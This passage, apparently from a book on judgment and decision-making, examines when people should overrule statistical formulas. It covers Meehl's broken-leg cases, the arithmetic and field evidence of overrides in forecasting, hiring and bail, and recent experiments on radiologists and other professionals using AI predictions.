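The two-source formula treats the person and the model as separate, but a model often learns from records that people's judgments have shaped. A doctor who suspects an infection orders a blood test, and the order itself enters the hospital's records. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, cite a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays. In that study, models that used only administrative data and records of staff activity, with no laboratory results, vital signs or notes, were nearly as accurate as models that used full medical records.

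An early version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial system that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, shows the possible consequences. For predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, the model had a .62 chance of scoring a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above one without it, where .50 is no better than a coin toss. That chance fell to .47 when researchers left out predictions made after the first sign that doctors were planning treatment. In a similar check, a newer version fell much less, from between .82 and .92 to between .80 and .90. Yang and colleagues warn that such drops don't measure exactly how much the doctors contributed, because leaving out predictions also changes the mix of patients.

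When a model contains this kind of hidden judgment, its predictions are likely to correlate highly with the doctors' own, so a separate rating from the same doctors may add little. The model may also be less accurate in a hospital where staff order the same tests for everyone, because a test order there doesn't depend on what a doctor suspects.

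## Letting the human overrule the formula

A formula that includes a doctor's opinion as a cue still determines the result. Most organisations prefer to show the formula's prediction to a person who can overrule it. The standard argument for letting people overrule formulas comes from Meehl, a leading advocate of formulas.

### The broken leg

Meehl's 1954 book has an example in which a sociologist uses an equation to predict whether a professor will go to the cinema on a given night, based on his age, subject and introversion score. The equation gives a probability of .90 for Professor X. Then the family doctor mentions that Professor X has just broken his leg, and no sensible person would stick with the equation. In the version that Meehl and Grove told later, the sociologist had built and checked the equation on 750 cases, none of which involved a broken leg, so the equation had no weight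 for one. A *broken-leg cue* is a rare, decisive fact that the formula doesn't contain and a person can notice.

In a 1957 article, Meehl asked when we should use our heads instead of the formula. He answered that we mostly have to use our heads, because no formula exists for most decisions. When a formula does exist and the clinician disagrees with it, he thought the clinician should prevail "provided the psychological situation is as clear as a broken leg", and otherwise "very, very seldom".

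Meehl also explained why a broken leg is such a clear reason to overrule the formula. An X-ray can settle whether the leg is broken, and long experience shows that broken legs keep people at home, whatever their age or introversion. The prediction needs no disputed theory. A therapist who overrides a formula because a patient's dream suggests hidden hostility has none of these advantages. Others may read the dream differently, its link to the patient's behaviour is uncertain, and that link may depend on the rest of the patient's personality.

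Anyone who dislikes a formula's answer can call their reason a broken leg, so Meehl wanted to score the clinician's claimed exceptions like any other predictions. A clinician who calls a case special is also making a claim about all the cases he would call special, and someone can count how often he and the formula are right about those. The count has to include every exception, not just the ones people remember, which is possible only if someone writes down the formula's prediction before the clinician changes it.

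### When an override pays

For yes-or-no predictions, the count leads to a simple formula. Suppose a person overrides a share k of all cases, and the formula was wrong in a share q of those. Reversing a wrong prediction makes it right, and reversing a right one makes it wrong. The person is therefore right in a share q of the overridden cases, where the formula would have been right in 1 − q, and overall accuracy changes by

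**k × [q − (1 − q)] = k(2q − 1).**

Overrides improve accuracy only if q, the share of overridden cases in which the formula was wrong, is more than half. If a formula is 75% accurate and the person picks cases at random, q is .25, so overriding 10% of cases lowers accuracy by .10 × (.75 − .25), or 5 percentage points. If the person picks well enough to raise q to .60, the same number of overrides raises accuracy by 2 points.

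As the formula gets more accurate, it becomes harder for q, the share of overridden predictions that were wrong, to exceed .5, because there are fewer mistakes to find. By Bayes' rule, q exceeds .5 only if the person is more than a/(1 − a) times as likely to override a wrong prediction as a right one, where a is the formula's accuracy.

| Formula's accuracy | Effect of overriding 10% of cases at random | How many times likelier the person must be to override a wrong prediction than a right one |
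|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 points | 1.5 |
| 75% | −5 points | 3 |
| 90% | −8 points | 9 |
| 95% | −9 points | 19 |

A person with real insight can still do harm by overriding the formula too often. Suppose that in 100 cases a clinician overrides it for two near-certain broken legs, where q is .9, and for ten cases that merely look odd, where q is .4. The two clear overrides gain 1.6 points on average and the ten doubtful ones lose 2.0, so the clinician does worse than the formula but would have beaten it by making only the first two.

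The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If following the formula when it is wrong does five times as much harm as overriding it when it is right, overriding does less harm on average whenever q is above one sixth. A doctor may then be right to admit a patient whose score is below the cut-off for admission, even if most such patients turn out to be well. But if the cut-off already reflects those harms, patients below it have a risk of less than one in six, and the doctor needs to know something the score doesn't include to justify admitting one of them.

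The Pennsylvania parole study can be used to estimate how much skill an override requires. The interviewers had no formula to overrule, but about a quarter of the parolees failed, so a rule that predicted success for everyone would have been right about 75% of the time. Suppose an interviewer had overridden that rule by predicting failure for one parolee in ten. If those yes-or-no predictions had correlated .06 with failure, as the best of the interviewers' actual ratings did, about 33% of the overrides would have been correct (q = .33) and accuracy would have dropped by more than 3 percentage points. If they had correlated .22, as the three-fact model did, q would have been about .54 and accuracy would have risen by less than 1 point.

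### Clinicians who saw the formula's answer

In 1989 Dawes, Faust and Meehl reviewed studies in which clinicians saw the formula's conclusion and could accept or reject it. In one of these, a 1984 study by Leli and Filskov, clinicians tried to identify progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence tests. A rule built on earlier patients was right in 83% of new cases. Working alone, inexperienced clinicians were right in 63% and experienced ones in 58%. Seeing the rule's answers raised these figures to 68% and 75%, and clinicians who relied on the rule more improved more.

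So seeing the rule's answers helped the clinicians, but their freedom to reject them left the clinicians less accurate than the rule alone. If the experienced clinicians departed from the rule in a fifth of cases, for example, the rule must have been wrong in about 30% of those. That would be better than the 17% expected from choosing cases to overrule at random, but well short of the 50% they needed to match the rule's accuracy.

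Dawes and colleagues describe a similar experiment with baseball fans, which Arkes, Dawes and Christensen published in 1986. People had to say which of several players had won the National League's Most Valuable Player award in a given year between 1940 and 1961. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the player whose team finished higher in the standings had won 70% of the time. Using that rule every time would have produced 14 correct answers. On average, both people who knew a lot about baseball and people who knew little got fewer. The knowledgeable group was more likely to remember who had won but did worse than the other group, apparently because they used the rule less often.

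Arkes and colleagues chose a rule with 70% accuracy because Goldberg's rule for telling psychosis from neurosis was about that accurate. In 1968 Goldberg gave experts his rule, but their diagnoses were still less valid than the rule's.

The 1989 review concluded that clinicians left to themselves find too many exceptions, so their mistaken changes outnumber the correct ones. It suggested that clinicians who overrode less often might do better than the formula, but nobody had tested this properly. Dawes and colleagues admitted in 1993 that researchers had studied overrides in only a few settings. They thought the low C in most lens model studies was a likely reason overrides had not helped, since a clinician who changes a weighted sum's prediction adds only the part of the judgment that a weighted sum leaves out.

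### Field evidence

Professionals at work are more likely than laboratory judges to find a broken leg. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) collected more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies based in Britain, where forecasters could change their software's figures. In *Man vs. Model?*, McNees (1990) obtained two sets of forecasts from four American teams that predicted the national economy, the model's own forecasts and the adjusted ones the team published. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that had introduced a test for job applicants and let recruiters overrule its recommendations.

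In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared New York City judges' decisions on whether to jail defendants before trial with the predictions of a machine-learning algorithm that the judges never saw. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang later studied pretrial decisions by judges who saw an algorithm's recommendation and could override it.

| Setting | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Company sales forecasts | Software's forecast and adjusted forecast against actual sales | Average percentage error fell by 3.6 points in three companies; adjustments raised it in the fourth |
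| National economic forecasts | Model's forecast and published forecast against the actual figures | Adjustment helped in 62% of 841 forecasts for the next quarter |
| Hiring | Recruiters who made many exceptions against those who made few | One standard deviation more exceptions went with 6–7% shorter job tenure |
| Bail, no algorithm shown | Judges against a simulated algorithm | Up to 25% less crime at the same jailing rate, or up to 42% fewer people jailed with no more crime |
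| Bail, algorithm shown | Each judge's overrides against the algorithm | 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it; 10% did better |

The results differ partly because the studies were designed differently. In the forecasting studies, researchers had the formula's and the human's predictions for the same event and later learned the outcome, which is the comparison Meehl wanted. The hiring study had to compare managers with one another. The New York study involved no overrides, so it shows that an algorithm could have done better than the judges, but not that judges who saw its predictions would have made them worse by overriding them.

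Evidence on parole and other supervision of offenders is thinner. In Ontario, corrections staff could override the risk level from a standard questionnaire, and Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo reported in 2012 that the overrides made it a worse predictor of reoffending. The economist Ilyana Kuziemko found a benefit from discretion in Georgia. When the state required some prisoners to serve 90% of their sentences, whatever the parole board thought, they broke more prison rules, completed fewer rehabilitation programmes and reoffended more. But Georgia replaced the board's discretion with a fixed term rather than a forecast, and the prisoners also lost a reason to behave well. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether the board predicted better than a formula would have.

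### Adjustments of the right size

A forecaster who adjusts a number can go wrong by moving it in the wrong direction or by moving it too far. McNees measured both mistakes with a ratio,

J = (published forecast − model's forecast)/(actual figure − model's forecast).

Suppose a model predicts growth of 2% and actual growth is 3%. If the forecaster publishes 2.5%, J is 0.5 and the adjustment was too small, but it halved the error. If the forecaster publishes 3.5%, J is 1.5 and the adjustment was too large, but it also halved the error. A published forecast of 4.5% gives a J of 2.5 and is worse than the model's. Any adjustment with a J between 0 and 2 reduces the error.

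In forecasts for the next quarter, J was negative in 26% of cases, meaning the forecaster had moved away from the truth. It was between 0 and 1 in 46%, between 1 and 2 in 17%, and above 2 in 11%. Forecasters adjusted too far or in the wrong direction in slightly more than half of the cases, yet their adjustments improved accuracy overall.

Both findings fit together if we look at average squared error. Let e be the model's error (the actual figure minus the model's forecast) and d the adjustment. The average squared error falls by

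avg(e²) − avg((e − d)²) = 2 avg(ed) − avg(d²) = avg(d²) × (2W − 1),

where W = avg(ed)/avg(d²) is the multiple of the adjustment that would have worked best. If W is 1, the forecaster's adjustments were the right size on average. If W is .7, they still helped, but the forecaster should have made them 30% smaller. Below .5 they did more harm than good, just as yes-or-no overrides do when q is below .5.

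McNees estimated W for each forecaster and each economic variable. For the next quarter, 32 of these weights were reliably below 1 and 13 reliably above it. His test of reliability was lenient, but the imbalance was even greater under a stricter one. Two of the four forecasters accounted for most of the overadjustment.

W was near .5 for the Dutch drug firm's forecasts. *Combining SKU-level sales forecasts from models and experts* reports that the best mixture, on average, gave the model and the expert roughly equal weight. For an expert for whom equal weights were best, accepting half of each adjustment would have reduced squared error, but accepting the adjustments in full would have gained nothing, because the expert's squared error would have been about the same as the model's.

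McNees found that adjustments improved 62% of 841 forecasts. But these forecasts covered at most 13 quarters, and errors for related figures, such as consumption and total output, tend to occur together. The 62% is therefore less certain than it would be with 841 independent forecasts. The evidence for longer forecasts is weaker still, though adjustment improved a similar share of them, 57% for a year ahead and 58% for two years.

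### What separates useful overrides from harmful ones

The economic forecasters did best where they had new information. Adjustments improved 90% of the next-quarter forecasts of short-term interest rates. McNees thinks this is because the models used quarterly data, while anyone could look up the current interest rate. For imports and changes in business inventories, forecasters had little reliable recent data, and adjustments usually made the forecasts worse. Corporate profits were an exception, because adjustments helped those forecasts even though profit figures come out late.

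At the companies that Fildes and Goodwin studied, a forecaster might know about an upcoming sales promotion that the software could not take into account. But people adjusted far more forecasts than such events could justify. On average they changed 75% of the software's forecasts, and at a food manufacturer 91%. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones did little and sometimes made it worse. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that forecasters make large adjustments only for a good reason, because a senior manager may ask about them if they go wrong. Forecasters seemed to make many of the small adjustments to show that they were doing their job.

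Downward adjustments also helped much more than upward ones, and more than a third of the upward ones raised a forecast that was already too high. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing. They calculate that allowing only downward adjustments would have cut the three companies' average error by more than 20 points, instead of 3.6.

That figure probably exaggerates the difference. Percentage error divides by actual sales, so it can be much larger when a forecast is too high than when it is too low. Predicting 100 units when 10 are sold is an error of 900%, while predicting 10 when 100 are sold is an error of 90%. The difference between upward and downward adjustments also appears in median errors, which extreme cases hardly affect, so the measure doesn't fully explain it. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues,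 2009) reached the same conclusions about the size and direction of adjustments.

An error score can mislead when people have a different goal from the formula. At the fourth company, a national retailer, upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%. But its forecasters were often estimating how much stock they needed to avoid running out, which is deliberately more than the most likely sales, so some of the measured error could reflect sensible planning. They had never said clearly which of the two they were estimating, so a colleague might take a stock target for a sales forecast. Fildes and Goodwin recommend forecasting the most likely sales first and then adding a separate allowance for the cost of running out.

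In hiring, recruiters' exceptions to a job test rarely reflected useful knowledge. The test rated 48% of applicants green, 32% yellow and 20% red, and workers with better ratings tended to stay longer. Retention mattered because firms spent several weeks training each worker, and the median worker left after 99 days. After firms introduced the test, new workers stayed about 25% longer.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception for each pair of applicants in the same pool where the recruiter hired the lower-scoring one and not the other. They divided the number of exceptions by the largest number possible to get the exception rate. Suppose three greens and two yellows apply for two jobs, and the recruiter hires one green and one yellow. The yellow was hired over two greens, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made six, so the exception rate is 2/6, or .33. The average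 rate was .22.

Recruiters who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner, even compared with recruiters at the same location who had similar applicants. Exceptions didn't bring in more productive workers either, judging by output per hour in the six firms that recorded it. If recruiters made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more should have hired better workers. We can't conclude from this comparison that the best number of exceptions is zero, since almost all recruiters made some. The results fit the idea that people have a few good reasons for exceptions but stretch them to cover doubtful cases.

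The researchers also couldn't see job offers, so a yellow might have been hired only because every green had turned the job down. They repeated the analysis for pools with at least as many greens as jobs, where this is less likely, and the result held.

People also differ in how well they override. Angelova and colleagues found that most bail judges' overrides were no better than random. The 10% who beat the algorithm seemed to make more use of relevant information that it lacked, and reacted less to striking but uninformative events. An organisation that could identify such people could let them override more often. It would need records of each person's overrides to do so, and a few lucky ones could make an ordinary judge look skilled.

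Limiting the number of overrides is a cruder method, but it doesn't require knowing who overrides well. Hoffman and colleagues mention later theoretical work that gives conditions under which a firm should cap its managers' exceptions. A cap would help most if people used their few exceptions on the clearest cases. But clinicians' confidence is only weakly related to their accuracy, so they might not choose well.

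When the same exception recurs, adding it to the formula makes more sense than overruling the formula each time. If a company often runs promotions, the software can estimate how much they usually raise sales. Dawes and colleagues advise people to "use their heads to improve their models". This works less well for true broken-leg cases, which are too rare for anyone to estimate their weight.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

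Fildes and McNees could score every adjustment because sales and economic growth happen whatever anyone predicts. But parole boards and courts learn the outcome only for the people they release, so even with careful records they could score only the overrides that led to release.

The missing outcomes could hide a judge's skill at spotting dangerous defendants, as critics suggested for the Pennsylvania interviewers, but they could also hide cases where the judge wrongly jailed people who would have done no harm.

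Kleinberg and colleagues used differences between judges to get around this. Courts in New York assign cases to judges more or less at random, so a lenient judge and a strict one see similar defendants. As an invented example, suppose each sees 100. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 20 fail to return to court. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 17 fail to return, so jailing ten more people prevented about three failures. The algorithm can start with the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all known, and pick the ten it considers riskiest. If six of those failed to return, jailing them would have left 14 failures among 80 people, against 17 for the strict judge. The method can test only whether an algorithm chooses better people to add to the ones a lenient judge has jailed, because it can't show what those already in jail would have done.

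In New York, the judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest. More than half of those released then failed to appear in court. If the judges had reassuring information about these people that the algorithm lacked, far fewer should have failed to appear.

Hoffman and colleagues partly solved this problem by looking at passed-over applicants who were hired in a later month. Greens who had lost out to a yellow stayed about 4% longer than the yellow, though this estimate is uncertain. When a recruiter chose a red first, greens and yellows hired later stayed about 14% and 12% longer than the red. These later hires may not represent all passed-over applicants, since most never got a job there.

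### Why people override

People make exceptions partly because it is easy to explain what has already happened. In the company meetings that Fildes and Goodwin watched, managers had a story for every movement in a sales graph. Customers had stocked up before a price rise, or they hadn't because interest rates were high. Fildes and Goodwin quote the writer Nassim Taleb's story about the day American forces captured Saddam Hussein, when Bloomberg News used the capture to explain a rise in the price of US government bonds and, half an hour later, a fall. Adjusting forecasts also feels like a skill, so forecasters may come to feel that they control random movements.

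Dawes thought that selective memory helps people keep faith in their own judgment. They easily recall someone who did better than predicted, such as a student with an unremarkable test score who earned a doctorate, and forget the many people whom the score predicted correctly. If clinicians wrote down their predictions before they knew the outcomes, they would have a fair sample of their successes and failures.

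Some judgments also help cause the outcomes they predict. An admissions officer who picks a student for a good programme may take credit when the student succeeds, although the programme produced much of the success. A waiter who expects a table to tip badly may serve it badly and get the small tip he predicted.

Dawes also met the objection that formulas themselves predict poorly. A dean who learned that a formula correlated .4 with later ratings of students, and the committee's judgment .2, replied that "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes answered that the formula accounted for 16% of the variation and the committee for 4%. Much of the other 84%, which the dean had assumed someone could predict, depends on things that haven't happened yet, such as whether a student joins a research group that falls apart. Dawes admitted that he too wanted the future to be predictable. People can see how poorly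 a formula predicts because it comes with a figure, but a committee can avoid measuring its own accuracy.

A formula's mistakes count heavily against it. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using Goldberg's rule for psychiatric diagnosis on the grounds that it made "obvious errors". A rule that is right 70% of the time will make some errors that look absurd to a clinician. Clinicians make more errors on the same task, but nobody compares the two. Experts may also see a formula as an insult. Bishop and Trout's *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment* describes a formula that predicted 83% of the variation in the auction prices of mature red Bordeaux, better than expert tasters did. One journalist described the wine trade's response as "somewhere between violent and hysterical".

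In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested how seeing a model make errors affects people's willingness to use it. People made forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and could stake their bonus on either a statistical model or a human forecaster. Those who had watched the model make predictions were less willing to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistakes. The researchers called this *algorithm aversion*.

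In a follow-up published in 2018, people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts, even slightly. This is a practical reason to allow overrides that would otherwise be harmful. If people are right 60% of the time alone and the formula is right 75% of the time, people who reversed a tenth of its predictions at random would still be right 70% of the time, compared with 60% if they ignored it.

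Later work shows that people don't always distrust algorithms. In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore found that ordinary people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Experienced forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary people did, and were less accurate as a result. In 2025 Qin and colleagues combined 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. People preferred AI to humans, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, when they thought it more capable and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they preferred humans by about half a standard deviation. These studies mostly measure what people prefer, not whether they override the right cases. But they suggest that resistance will be strongest in medicine, admissions and parole, where people want to be treated as individuals.

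### Dawes on the ethics of formulas

That wish was behind the ethical objection Dawes took most seriously. At a fair in Los Angeles, he overheard a young woman say it was "horribly unfair" that a psychology department had rejected her based on numbers, without an interview. She asked how they could tell what she was like. Dawes answered that they couldn't, and that an interview wouldn't have told them either. Her grades recorded three and a half years of work, and a half-hour conversation was unlikely to be a better or fairer guide. He thought it unethical for a committee to rely on its own impressions without evidence that they improved on the formula.

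Exceptions can also harm people the decision-maker never meets. If a committee admits someone with a low score because of a special talent, it turns away someone with a higher score who might have shown an equally impressive talent if anyone had looked. This argument is strong where places are limited, but weaker for parole, where releasing one prisoner doesn't keep another inside.

The young woman was also objecting to having no chance to speak. Dawes's reply is convincing if an interview would only have produced another weak prediction. But a hearing also lets people correct a mistake in the record or point out a broken leg. In Louisiana, a prisoner with a moderate risk score no longer gets that chance. An organisation could offer a hearing for this purpose without counting the interviewer's general impression.

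Deciding by rule can also be more open than deciding by committee. In 1977 Goldberg told potential applicants to Oregon's psychology department exactly how it combined their test scores and grades, the total below which applying was not worthwhile, and their chances above it. Some people called this dehumanizing. Dawes and colleagues considered it more ethical than letting people pay a fee and wait for a rejection that the department could have predicted.

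In 1970 Dawes proposed that a university committee use a point system to decide which departments would lose fellowships, and was told that "you can't systemize human judgment". Six months later the committee adopted a point system because it had found that it couldn't defend cuts made by intuition.

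## Who should make the final call when the formula is an AI system

A trained image classifier is a formula in Meehl's sense because it always gives the same answer for the same image, even though it may use every pixel of an X-ray while Goldberg's rule for psychiatric diagnosis combined only five test scores. (A chatbot may give different answers to the same question, so it has some of a human judge's inconsistency.) The older research therefore leads to predictions about AI advice, four of which are specific enough to test.

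1. When a person and a model have the same recorded information and someone can measure the outcome, the model should decide.
2. When people know something the model doesn't, an organisation should collect their judgment and put it into a fixed rule.
3. If people can override the model freely, their decisions will on average be less accurate than the model's, unless overrides are rare and someone checks them.
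4. When there is no record of outcomes, a model of the judges or an average of several judges is the best substitute.

### Experiments with AI advice

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pool experiments that compare people working alone, AI systems working alone, and people working with an AI system. Their 2024 analysis covered 106 such studies, mostly of older kinds of AI. In the 2024 analysis, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

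*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the result of combining people with an AI system depended on which was more accurate. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were more accurate, but fell short of the AI system by 0.54 when the AI system was more accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the combinations lost accuracy on decisions but did better on creating content, and that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss.

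When a person and an AI system disagree on yes-or-no questions, the more accurate of the two must be right more than half the time. So only a person who is less accurate than the system has to be selective about when to overrule it.

The October 2026 update covers only generative AI, with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI system alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35.

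The two samples contain different tasks and people, so the fall from −0.23 to −0.35 doesn't show that teamwork is getting worse. Both figures are probably somewhat too negative, because choosing the better of two measured scores after the fact tends to favour one raised by chance, which sets the standard slightly too high. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for the update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Results varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace.

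Still, two largely separate sets of studies have found that people who see advice from a stronger system usually fail to match it, as the prediction about free overrides implies. They provide less evidence about people who have knowledge of their own. Rastogi, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* that some experiments give untrained online workers a task that requires expertise, and others make it impossible for the person to know something the model doesn't. Meehl would have predicted a poor result in such an experiment, but it doesn't show how well a doctor who has met the patient would do.

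### Radiologists with and without AI

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which professionals did have extra information. They recruited 227 radiologists, most of them through companies that read X-rays remotely for American hospitals. The radiologists looked at chest X-rays of past Stanford patients, estimated the probability of various conditions and said whether each patient needed treatment or follow-up.

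Everyone saw the X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI system's probabilities, the patient's clinical history (the doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), both or neither. The AI system, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 X-rays and used no clinical histories. Most chest diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five chest specialists as the correct diagnosis.

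Agarwal and colleagues ran the experiment in three versions. In the first, 159 radiologists saw each patient only once. In the second, 33 radiologists judged the same 60 patients under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier answers. In the third, 35 radiologists judged 50 patients without the AI system's predictions and then again with them. The last two versions show how seeing the prediction changes a radiologist's opinion of the same X-ray.

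CheXpert had an 85% chance of rating a randomly chosen patient with a condition above one without it, which was better than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined its prediction with a radiologist's own estimate reached 88%. Radiologists who saw the prediction gave estimates 18% closer to the system's and took 4% longer, but on average they did no better than those who didn't see it. Seeing the clinical history did help, bringing their estimates 4% closer to the specialists' diagnosis.

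The radiologists knew something that CheXpert didn't, and a fixed rule could use it, but they didn't make good use of CheXpert's predictions. This supports both the prediction about free overrides and the advice to put human knowledge into a rule. The 88% is slightly too high because the researchers fitted the formula to the same cases they tested it on, but the formula has too few weights for that to matter much.

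#### How they weighed the prediction

Agarwal and colleagues describe the radiologists' reasoning with odds, meaning the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. On a logarithmic scale, someone who uses evidence correctly adds the weight of the new evidence to the odds they started with. The radiologists' answers fitted this equation best:

log(odds after seeing the AI) = 0.88 × log(own odds) + 0.26 × (weight of the AI's evidence)

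Both multipliers would be 1 if the radiologists used the evidence correctly. Suppose a radiologist thinks a condition is 20% likely, and the AI system's prediction is new evidence that should multiply the odds by ten. The correct probability is 71%, but a radiologist with the average multipliers would arrive at only 35%.

The AI prediction sometimes made radiologists less accurate because they treated it as independent of their own opinion, although both came from the same X-ray. They also gave the prediction too little weight, but that can't explain the loss of accuracy, because someone who moves part of the way in the right direction still improves.

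For example, suppose that 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist estimates a patient's chance of having it at 70%, and an AI system's estimate is 30%. Taken alone, 30% is evidence for the condition because it is above the usual rate, so the radiologist raises their estimate. But if the system based its lower estimate on the same X-ray, the radiologist should probably lower theirs.

The researchers estimate that seeing the prediction moved radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments, which increased their average error by .042. In another 25.1%, it moved them in the right direction without overshooting, and their error fell by .095. In the remaining 52.4%, it moved them in the right direction but could make them overshoot, and their error rose by .032. Weighted by their share of assessments, these changes add up to almost zero.

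#### Sharing cases or splitting them

Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should diagnose each patient. They assumed that a radiologist's reading costs $10, with or without AI, and that the AI system's costs nothing. For one common finding, airspace opacity, the system should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100. If a missed diagnosis is very costly, radiologists should handle about half of the cases, mainly those where the system is uncertain, and should read most of them without seeing its prediction.

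If radiologists combined the evidence perfectly, sharing cases would often be better than splitting them. Even then, the AI system would decide 21% of cases alone if a missed diagnosis cost $10,000, because a radiologist who saw its prediction would reach the same decision. The case for splitting therefore depends on how people currently use AI predictions. About 48% of the radiologists improved with AI. Neither experience nor accuracy without AI reliably predicted who would, but a 2026 reanalysis found that people with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more.

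The advice to split cases has limits. Radiologists who know they only get cases where the AI system is uncertain may judge them differently. The study also used the opinion of other radiologists as the correct diagnosis, and CheXpert dates from 2019. Vaccaro and colleagues provide some independent support, since human-AI combinations in their update did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work. That is only a correlation, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

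### Counting the same evidence twice

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, analyse what happens when people ignore the overlap between their own information and an AI system's. In one of their examples, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient and the other's result isn't yet known, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If both flag the patient and their mistakes are independent, the chance is 83%. But if the AI system merely repeats what the doctor saw in the same test result, the chance is still 6.5%, and a doctor who takes the second flag as confirmation will be badly overconfident.

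Their general model starts with a pool of independent cues about some quantity. The person and the AI system each have some of these cues, and the two sets may overlap. Let τ<sub>H</sub> be the strength of the person's evidence and τ<sub>A</sub> the strength of the AI system's, measured as precision (1 divided by the variance of the error). Let τ<sub>0</sub> be the strength of what everyone knows before seeing the case, and λ the share of the AI system's cues that the person already has.

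A person who ignores the overlap gives each source a weight in proportion to its strength. Working out the average squared error from these assumptions gives

**error with AI advice = (τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>H</sub> + τ<sub>A</sub> + 2λτ<sub>A</sub>)/(τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>H</sub> + τ<sub>A</sub>)²**

The error is 1/(τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>H</sub>) for the person alone and 1/(τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>A</sub>) for the AI system alone. The term 2λτ<sub>A</sub> is the cost of double counting. Comparing the formulas shows that advice makes the person less accurate when

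τ<sub>A</sub> < (2λ − 1)(τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>H</sub>).

This can only happen if the person already has more than half of the AI system's cues. The table gives an example with τ<sub>0</sub> = 1, τ<sub>H</sub> = 4 and λ = .75.

| Strength of the AI's evidence | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI, ignoring the overlap | Person with AI, allowing for the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | .200 | .333 | .204 | .193 |
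| 4 | .200 | .200 | .185 | .179 |
| 5 | .200 | .167 | .175 | .165 |

A person who ignores the overlap should work alone when the AI system is weaker, use its advice when the two are about equally good, and leave the decision to the system when it is stronger. If the overlap is large enough (above .9 in this example), using the advice is never the best option for this person. Someone who allows for the overlap does best by using the advice in every row.

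Amin and colleagues argue that λ stays about the same as AI systems improve, because a better system draws more cues from the same pool. λ changes when systems get access to a new kind of data. They conclude that if people don't learn to use AI better, the system alone will eventually outperform a person using it. But this can happen only if the system acquires most of the person's evidence. By the formulas above, if it can never get more than half, the person with AI always does better than the system alone, even when the person double counts.

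The model assumes that people know how accurate they and the AI system are, which the radiologists apparently didn't. An organisation can avoid double counting by recording the person's opinion before they see the prediction, then combining the two with a formula. The two-source formula from the section on putting judgment into formulas allows for the overlap automatically.

### When nobody records the outcome

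Radiology also offers a partial test of the fallback for missing outcomes. CheXpert learned from labels that software extracted from radiologists' reports, so it is largely a model of radiologists. Like Goldberg's models of clinicians, it did better than most of the people it imitated. The researchers used the other fallback, an average of several judges, as the correct diagnosis to compare everyone with.

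This supports the prediction only if the five specialists were right. A mistake that most radiologists make would count as correct, and a system trained on radiologists' reports would probably repeat it. Agarwal and colleagues tried several other definitions of the correct diagnosis and got similar results, but all of them relied on radiologists' opinions. They argue that patients would still benefit from getting a consensus from several experts instead of one radiologist's view. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't show that the system detects disease better than radiologists do.

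### AI systems that choose their own cues

Dawes thought people were needed to choose and code the cues, and that a formula should then add them up. In the radiology experiment, people's advantage came from clinical histories, which CheXpert lacked because privacy rules and practical obstacles make them hard to collect for training. Newer systems can read written records and decide what to ask next.

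A Microsoft study published in *Science* in October 2026 tested a system of this kind, called MAI-DxO. It simulates a panel of clinical experts and chooses which questions to ask the patient and which examinations and tests to order (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Develops AI Tool That Can Diagnose 'Sequentially' Like A Doctor*, 2026). Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) compares it with generalist physicians who worked through the same simulated cases.

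| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians with reference materials |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% correct | 36% correct |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% correct | 47% correct |

The physicians, working without textbooks or internet searches, were right in 22% of the hard cases, according to 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a report from the South Korean news site iNews24. Microsoft estimated that the tests used by its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, cost far less than usual.

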